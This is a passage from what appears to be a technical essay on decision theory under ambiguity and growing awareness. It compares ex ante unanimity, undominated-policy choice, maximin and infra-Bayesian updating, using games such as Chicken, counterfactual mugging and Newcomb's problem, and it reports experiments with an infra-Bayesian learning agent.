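Alice may also be unable to settle on a single revised prior. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ambiguity under growing awareness*, model someone who has one prior before a discovery and may have several after it. In *Learning under unawareness* (2022), newly discovered possibilities start out ambiguous and become less so as evidence accumulates. An agent that began with one prior could therefore end up with a set of models.

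Macé and colleagues don't apply ex ante unanimity to the unforeseen type, so this example is an inference from the definitions. Suppose Alice's original default is to swerve and none of her models includes a crazy predictor. They all endorse always daring, which is worth 0 instead of −1, so she adopts it. The predictor then dares, and she thinks of the crazy type. She keeps her old models, which now give that type a probability of zero, and adds others in which p is as high as 0.3.

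Since an endorsement must hold in every model, adding models can remove an endorsement but never create one. Always daring loses its endorsement over swerving, because it is worth −3 at p = 0.3. Swerving doesn't gain an endorsement over daring, because the old models still rule that out. Alice's choice therefore depends on which of the two is now her default.

If her default is the plan she has already adopted, she keeps daring, as a closed-minded agent would. A normal predictor can't exploit her, but she crashes into a crazy one. If her default is still the original fallback, she swerves, and a normal predictor who foresees this will dare.

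| Range of p across Alice's models | One revised prior at the midpoint | Many models, default is the adopted plan | Many models, default is the original fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.08 | Dare | Dare | Dare |
| 0 to 0.14 | Dare | Dare | Swerve |
| 0 to 0.3 | Swerve | Dare | Swerve |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |

With the original fallback, Alice is easier to exploit than an open-minded agent with one prior, because an opponent only has to get her to take seriously one model in which p is above 0.1. If the adopted plan were her default instead, the opponent would have to persuade her to discard every model in which p is 0.1 or lower.

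Treating an adopted policy as the new default allowed Elga's bettor to finish the pair of bets, but here it keeps Alice on a collision course. Going back to the original default isn't always possible. If the bettor has accepted bet A and then realises that the bookmaker may not pay, "decline both" is no longer an option, and the unanimity rule doesn't provide another default.

The claim that awareness growth can't create an endorsement also depends on Alice keeping her old models. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* assumes that an agent who learns of new types gives at least some of them a positive probability. If Alice followed that principle, she would discard the models in which p is zero. If all her revised models then put p between 0.15 and 0.3, as in the last row of the table, they would all endorse swerving.

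Becoming aware of a new possibility can even shrink the set of priors. Grant, Guerdjikova and Quiggin (*Ambiguity and awareness*, 2019) suppose that people have several priors because they are unaware of a proposition that matters. They would hold one prior if the proposition were true and another if it were false. When they become aware of it, they give it a probability and average the two priors using that probability, so the set gets smaller. With full awareness, only one prior remains.

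In Chicken, Alice might have one model with p at 0.02 and another with p at 0.3 because she has not considered whether the predictor grew up in a town where daring is a matter of honour. If she then considers this and gives each possibility a probability of one half, her two models merge into one with p at 0.16. Swerving is better than always daring under the merged model, but not under both of the original models.

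New ideas can also add policies. If Alice first thinks of daring back one time in five after she has settled on always daring, the new policy may rate higher under all her models, even though their ratings of the two policies she started with haven't changed.

### When new choices appear

Petersen asks a related question about agents that can't rank some outcomes. Such an agent might discover after one choice that it has more to make, and gradually come to behave as if it had a complete ranking. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* calls this trammelling, meaning that repeated choices shrink the set of options the agent may pick from.

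Suppose the traveller who can't rank Rome against Oslo must choose between a Rome ticket with $100 and an Oslo ticket alone. The traveller takes the Oslo ticket, then unexpectedly gets a chance to swap it for a Rome ticket without the $100. The traveller still can't rank these two tickets, but the Rome ticket alone is worse than the Rome ticket with $100, which the traveller could have had. Petersen extends his two-step rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, to forbid choosing anything worse than an option the agent knew it had earlier. The traveller must therefore keep the Oslo ticket, as if Oslo were better than Rome.

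A traveller who had known about the swap from the start would have ruled out that route when choosing a plan. In Petersen's view, nothing shrinks in that case, because the restriction was part of the original choice. With awareness growth, the restriction arises only after the plan has been chosen.

He proves two limits on this. If the newly discovered choices lead only to outcomes that were already available, the agent remains as free as before. If they lead to new outcomes, the agent keeps at least some of its freedom. When the outcomes fall into groups such that the agent can rank everything within a group and nothing across groups, it can always choose freely among at least as many outcomes as there are groups. The traveller's outcomes form two groups, so the choice between Rome with the cash and Oslo stays open.

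The agent may still regret what it did. A traveller who takes the first ticket offered may learn that turning it down would have led to a better one. Petersen points out that an agent with a complete ranking can have the same regret, so he attributes it to unawareness rather than to gaps in the agent's preferences.

Petersen's proofs cover only decisions without chance events. He left the other cases for later work but didn't expect them to change his main conclusions. Alice's case is harder because she doesn't know which type of predictor she faces, and the normal type predicts how she would respond to a discovery and uses that prediction to choose what she will discover. Petersen refers readers to Macé and colleagues for agents that stick to a plan as their awareness grows.

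## Can an agent be updateless and still use a set of models?

An agent can use a set of models to choose a plan and still stick to that plan later. Updatelessness concerns the standpoint from which an agent judges its policies, while unanimity concerns how it compares them when its models disagree. These are separate questions, so there are four combinations. The table shows what each kind of agent does with Omega's request and with Elga's two bets, assuming the agent can't bind itself and all its models give Omega at least a 0.05 chance of honouring the prize.

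| | One prior | A set of models |
|---|---|---|
| Judges by current probabilities | Refuses Omega after tails; accepts at least one bet | Refuses Omega after tails; may decline both bets |
| Judges from time zero | Pays Omega; accepts at least one bet | Pays Omega; never declines both bets |

Ex ante unanimity belongs in the bottom right corner, as long as the agent keeps applying it as of time zero. Two other rules, which need no default, also belong there. One lets the agent pick any undominated policy, and the other selects the policy with the best worst case.

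### Picking an undominated policy and keeping to it

At time zero, this agent removes every policy that some other policy dominates. It picks any one of the remaining policies and follows that policy whatever it observes. With Elga's bets, it may plan to take A, B or both. If its models include one in which Omega never hands over the prize, it may plan either to pay or to refuse.

In ordinary problems, the agent rarely has to override its later judgement. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2011) discusses the statistician Peter Walley's ordering, which ranks one plan at least as high as another only if it does at least as well under every distribution. Walley showed that, with this ordering, updating every distribution is the only right response to evidence. This fits Ekholm and Baker's theorem that the updated models never unanimously reject the next step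 of an undominated policy. So the agent needs to be updateless only to finish plans whose next step its models disagree about, and to deal with predictors.

In the game of Chicken from Macé and colleagues, suppose again that Alice's models put p, the probability of a crazy predictor, between 0.02 and 0.3. Always daring is then worth between −0.2 and −3 and swerving when dared is worth −1, so neither policy dominates the other and she may adopt either. Under ex ante unanimity, her default would have decided between them, but here nothing does, so her choice might depend on a whim or on which policy she thought of first.

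Her pick works as a commitment only if the predictor can foresee it. Suppose he knows her models and her rule but not her pick, and his payoffs mirror hers. He will swerve if he thinks the chance that she picked daring is more than one in ten. In that case, Alice would lose nothing to him even if she had picked swerving. But a predictor who can foresee that pick will dare against her.

Once Alice has picked daring, she is as stubborn as any other updateless agent and crashes into crazy predictors. Thinking of new possibilities doesn't force her to reconsider either, because if she keeps her old models, adding new ones can't make her policy dominated, except by breaking a tie. This stops an opponent from talking her out of daring by revealing new dangers, but it also stops a friend from doing so.

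### Choosing the best worst case

The other rule gives each policy a single score, its expected utility under whichever model is worst for it:

maximise over π the smallest value, across all models m, of EUₘ(π)

Economists call this maximin. In Chicken, the worst case is −3 for daring and −1 for swerving, so Alice swerves. A normal predictor foresees this and dares, and she loses 1 in every game. She yields even though every one of her models gives the normal type a probability of at least 0.7, because her rule uses only the model in which crazy predictors are most common.

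| Range of p | Undominated policies | Best worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.08 | Dare | Dare |
| 0.02 to 0.3 | Dare or swerve | Swerve |
| 0.15 to 0.3 | Swerve | Swerve |

Secret randomising helps here too. Daring back slightly more than one time in ten improves Alice's worst case to about −0.57.

When one of two policies has the same value under every model, as swerving does, worst-case choice gives the same answer as ex ante unanimity with that policy as the default, because the alternative has the better worst case only if it beats the fixed value under every model. The two rules can differ when both policies' values vary. For example, if the probability of No-mega is between 0.1 and 0.6, paying Omega is worth at least $1,980 and refusing at least $1,000, so a worst-case agent pays. But refusing is better by $4,020 under one of the agent's models, so unanimity would rule out paying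 if refusing were the default.

Worst-case choice prevents some collisions. With estimates of c from 0.1 to 0.5, the two AIs that could each lock in a demand for 60 percent of a resource would both settle for 40 percent. But worst-case choice would also make the two scheduling assistants miss each other, because each would go to the other's favourite slot.

The rule does not protect the agent against an opponent who moves first and leaves it a guaranteed payoff. If the value of resisting ranges from 1.85 to 4.1 across the agent's models, the agent will accept any guaranteed payoff above 1.85.

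An opponent can also easily scare the agent into swerving. Suppose p is between 0.02 and 0.08 in all of Alice's models, so she has adopted daring. Her opponent then tells her about a kind of predictor she had never considered, and she adds a model with p at 0.3. If she is open-minded and applies the rule again, she swerves, even if she keeps all her old models.

### Why the worst case changes after an observation

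A worst-case agent that updates can often foresee that it will drop its plan. In an example from Grünwald and Halpern, an agent sees a signal, either 0 or 1, and must then guess a digit that is also 0 or 1. The agent knows that the digit is 1 with probability 2/3, but not how the signal relates to the digit. Its set of models therefore contains every joint distribution of digit and signal consistent with that probability.

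In advance, the best policy is to guess 1 whatever the signal, which is right two-thirds of the time under every distribution. After either signal, the updated probabilities that the digit is 1 range from 0 to 1. This is dilation, as with White's painted coin. Under the worst-case rule, the agent now guesses at random with equal chances, so it is right half the time. If a correct guess earns one point, an agent that expects to do this should be willing to give up to a sixth of a point to avoid seeing the signal.

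Grünwald and Halpern explain the change by imagining a bookie who picks a distribution from the set to make the agent lose. If he must pick before the signal arrives, he can make the digit 1 less likely after one signal only by making it more likely after the other, so always guessing 1 works well. If he can wait for the signal, he can pick a distribution on which that signal rules out 1, whichever signal it is. The agent made its plan against a bookie who picks before the signal, but when it updates every distribution and then looks for the worst case, it is guarding against one who picks afterward. Grünwald and Halpern argue that there is no real inconsistency as long as the agent knows which game it is playing.

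On this picture, an updateless worst-case agent always plays against the early bookie, which would be a mistake if a real opponent could adjust the odds after seeing the signal. But the agent can allow for such an opponent and stay updateless by including him in its models at time zero. It would enlarge its set of models the way Bastianello and colleagues enlarged their group of climate experts, by combining one distribution's probabilities for the signal with other distributions' probabilities for what follows.

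A set that already contains all these combinations is called rectangular, and Grünwald and Halpern prove that updating on such a set is also optimal in advance. But enlarging a set to make it rectangular can discard a lot of information. In the guessing game, the enlarged set contains every possible distribution, so the agent no longer knows that 1 is the more likely digit and guesses at random from the start.

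An agent can't always recover its original plan by ignoring some of the evidence, either. Grünwald and Halpern show this with the Monty Hall problem, where a car is behind one of three doors and you choose door 1. The host opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let you switch for a very small charge. You don't know how he chooses when both other doors hide goats. In advance, the best worst-case policy is to always switch. If you update every distribution after he opens a door and then choose the best worst-case option, you switch slightly less than half the time. If you ignore which door he opened, you stay.

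### Keeping track of branches that did not occur

Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism is the most fully worked-out theory of updateless worst-case choice. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy explained that its original purpose was to handle worlds too complex for any of an agent's hypotheses to describe exactly. A hypothesis might specify that every second bit in a sequence is zero and leave the other bits open. Such a hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which every second bit is zero.

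An infra-Bayesian agent can give ordinary prior weights to many hypotheses of this kind and assume the worst only within each one. This can limit the influence of an extreme model. Suppose Alice has one hypothesis on which p is between 0.02 and 0.08 and another on which it is between 0.02 and 0.3. The worst-case value of daring is −0.8 under the first and −3 under the second. If the second has a weight of 0.05, daring is worth −0.91 overall, so she dares. She would swerve if that weight were above about 0.09. But this works only if she is willing to weight her hypotheses, and an agent adopts a set of models partly because it lacks grounds for weights.

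Kosoy and Appel found that plain sets of distributions have no dynamically consistent update rule, so they added information to each distribution. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use a simple version of the resulting object, the affine measure. It values a function f, which gives the return from each possible history, as:

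a(f) = λ × E_μ[f] + b

Here μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale factor and b is a constant. When an observation arrives, the agent keeps the part of μ that is consistent with it and doesn't scale that part back up to a total of 1. It adds to b the return it had expected from the branches the observation ruled out. Afterwards, it rescales the whole set together, which doesn't affect how its options rank.

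We can see what b does with two distributions from the guessing game, F and G. On both, the signal is equally likely to be 0 or 1. On F, the digit is 1 with probability 1/3 after signal 0 and with probability 1 after signal 1. G swaps these two probabilities. The agent planned always to guess 1, and it sees signal 0. The branch with signal 1 was worth 1/2 on F and 1/6 on G, so these are the two values of b.

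| Choice after signal 0 | Value on F | Value on G | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 1, ignoring the other branch | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Guess at random, ignoring the other branch | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Guess 1, including the other branch | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Guess at random, including the other branch | 3/4 | 5/12 | 5/12 |

The agent guesses at random if it ignores the other branch, but keeps to its plan if it includes that branch, because F is bad for guessing 1 now but would have been good for guessing 1 after the other signal.

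Unlike Bayes' rule, this update depends on the agent's utility function and on what it would have done in the other branches. Economists had found a similar dependence. Hanany and Klibanoff, in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, keep worst-case choice consistent by updating only some of the priors, selected according to the choice problem. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide algorithms for this that take as input the available payoffs, the plan that was best in advance, or both. An agent can therefore update and still act exactly as an updateless agent would, but it has to remember much more than its current probabilities.

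### How the theory handles Omega

The constant b isn't enough to make an agent pay Omega, because if the set contains only one distribution, b adds the same amount to every option and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. The agent also needs a way to represent that the prize on heads depends on what it would do on tails.

Kosoy solves this by leaving Omega's prediction completely open and treating a false prediction as infinitely good for the agent. An agent that plans for the worst case ignores infinitely good outcomes, so it acts as if Omega will be right. The infinite reward looked like a trick at first, but Kosoy and Appel later replaced it with an empty set of distributions, which represents an impossible event.

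The forum post *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism* applies this to counterfactual mugging. It measures losses on a scale where winning $10,000 is 0, winning nothing is about 0.99, and losing $100 is 1. A branch that contradicts Omega's prediction adds no loss.

| Policy | Loss if Omega predicts payment | Loss if Omega predicts refusal | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.50 |
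| Refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The agent pays, and its loss of 0.50 corresponds to the familiar average gain of $4,950. But this calculation assumes that Omega is honest. If the agent's set also included a model in which Omega never hands over the prize, the worst case for paying, judged before the toss, would be an average loss of $50, and the agent would refuse.

The same method works for an odd kind of blackmail. There is a 1 percent chance that your house has termites, which would cost you $1 million. A blackmailer who knows whether you have termites, and can predict what you will do, sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. A policy of paying costs $10,990 on average, because the letter then arrives whenever you have no termites. A policy of refusing costs $10,000 on average, so an infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

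The theory has trouble when a false prediction would never be tested. Suppose you can see inside two boxes. One holds $1,000, and Omega put $1 million in the other only if it predicted that you would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million. If Omega wrongly predicted that you would take both, you find the second box empty and never get to prove the prediction wrong. The agent's worst case is an empty box whatever it plans to do on seeing a full one, so it has no reason to plan to leave the $1,000.

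Kosoy and Appel call a problem pseudocausal if, roughly, what happens can't depend on what the agent would do in situations that have zero probability. If an agent faces a pseudocausal problem repeatedly and has the right hypothesis in its prior, its payoff approaches that of updateless decision theory.

Parfit's hitchhiker appears to fail this condition if the driver is infallible. A driver who wrongly predicts that you won't pay leaves you in the desert, where you can't prove him wrong. Blackmail and Chicken are less of a problem, since a blackmailer who wrongly expects you to give in will threaten you and find out that you don't. So an infra-Bayesian agent seems better able to deter threats than to get others to trust it.

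A little noise helps the agent in the two-box problem. If Omega sometimes fills the second box by mistake, the agent can show what it does when that box is full, and over enough rounds it learns to leave the $1,000. The agent can also create noise by occasionally acting at random. Kosoy said this works but seemed "a little hacky".

### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent and tested it on small problems.

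In one, the agent repeatedly chooses between two arms of a gambling machine. The chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 on arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 on arm 2, and it may change at every step, perhaps chosen by an adversary. Arm 2 guarantees an average of at least 0.4, so the agent always pulls it, even if arm 1 would keep rewarding it more often. The Bayesian agents in the comparison were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, so some of them chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2, which makes this a fairly weak test.

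They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a visible $1 sits beside a closed box that holds $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Taking one box is better when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and the agent switched between one box and two at that accuracy. But they had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so an updateless agent with one prior would have done just as well.

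The most informative experiment added a trap: in risky worlds, the better arm sometimes lost the agent 1,000. That arm paid off with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better, but no prior over whether the world was risky. Regret is how much less an agent is expected to earn than it would with the best policy for the true world.

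| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.99 for risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 0.01 for risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These Bayesian agents always pulled the arm that looked best. A second kind of Bayesian agent, which explored more, did nearly as badly with the wrong prior. With the right prior, its median regret in mostly risky worlds was 28.8, three times the infra-Bayesian agent's.

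Compared with a Bayesian that had an accurate prior and always pulled the arm that looked best, the infra-Bayesian agent did equally well in mostly risky worlds. In mostly safe worlds, it avoided the catastrophes that struck 1.5 percent of the Bayesian's runs, but its median regret was about a hundred times higher. Its clearest advantage was protection against a badly wrong prior. Alice faces a similar trade-off in Chicken, where swerving protects her from crazy predictors but lowers her payoff if few of them are crazy. But a normal predictor dares because he expects Alice to swerve, whereas the agent's caution doesn't make the gambling machine more dangerous.
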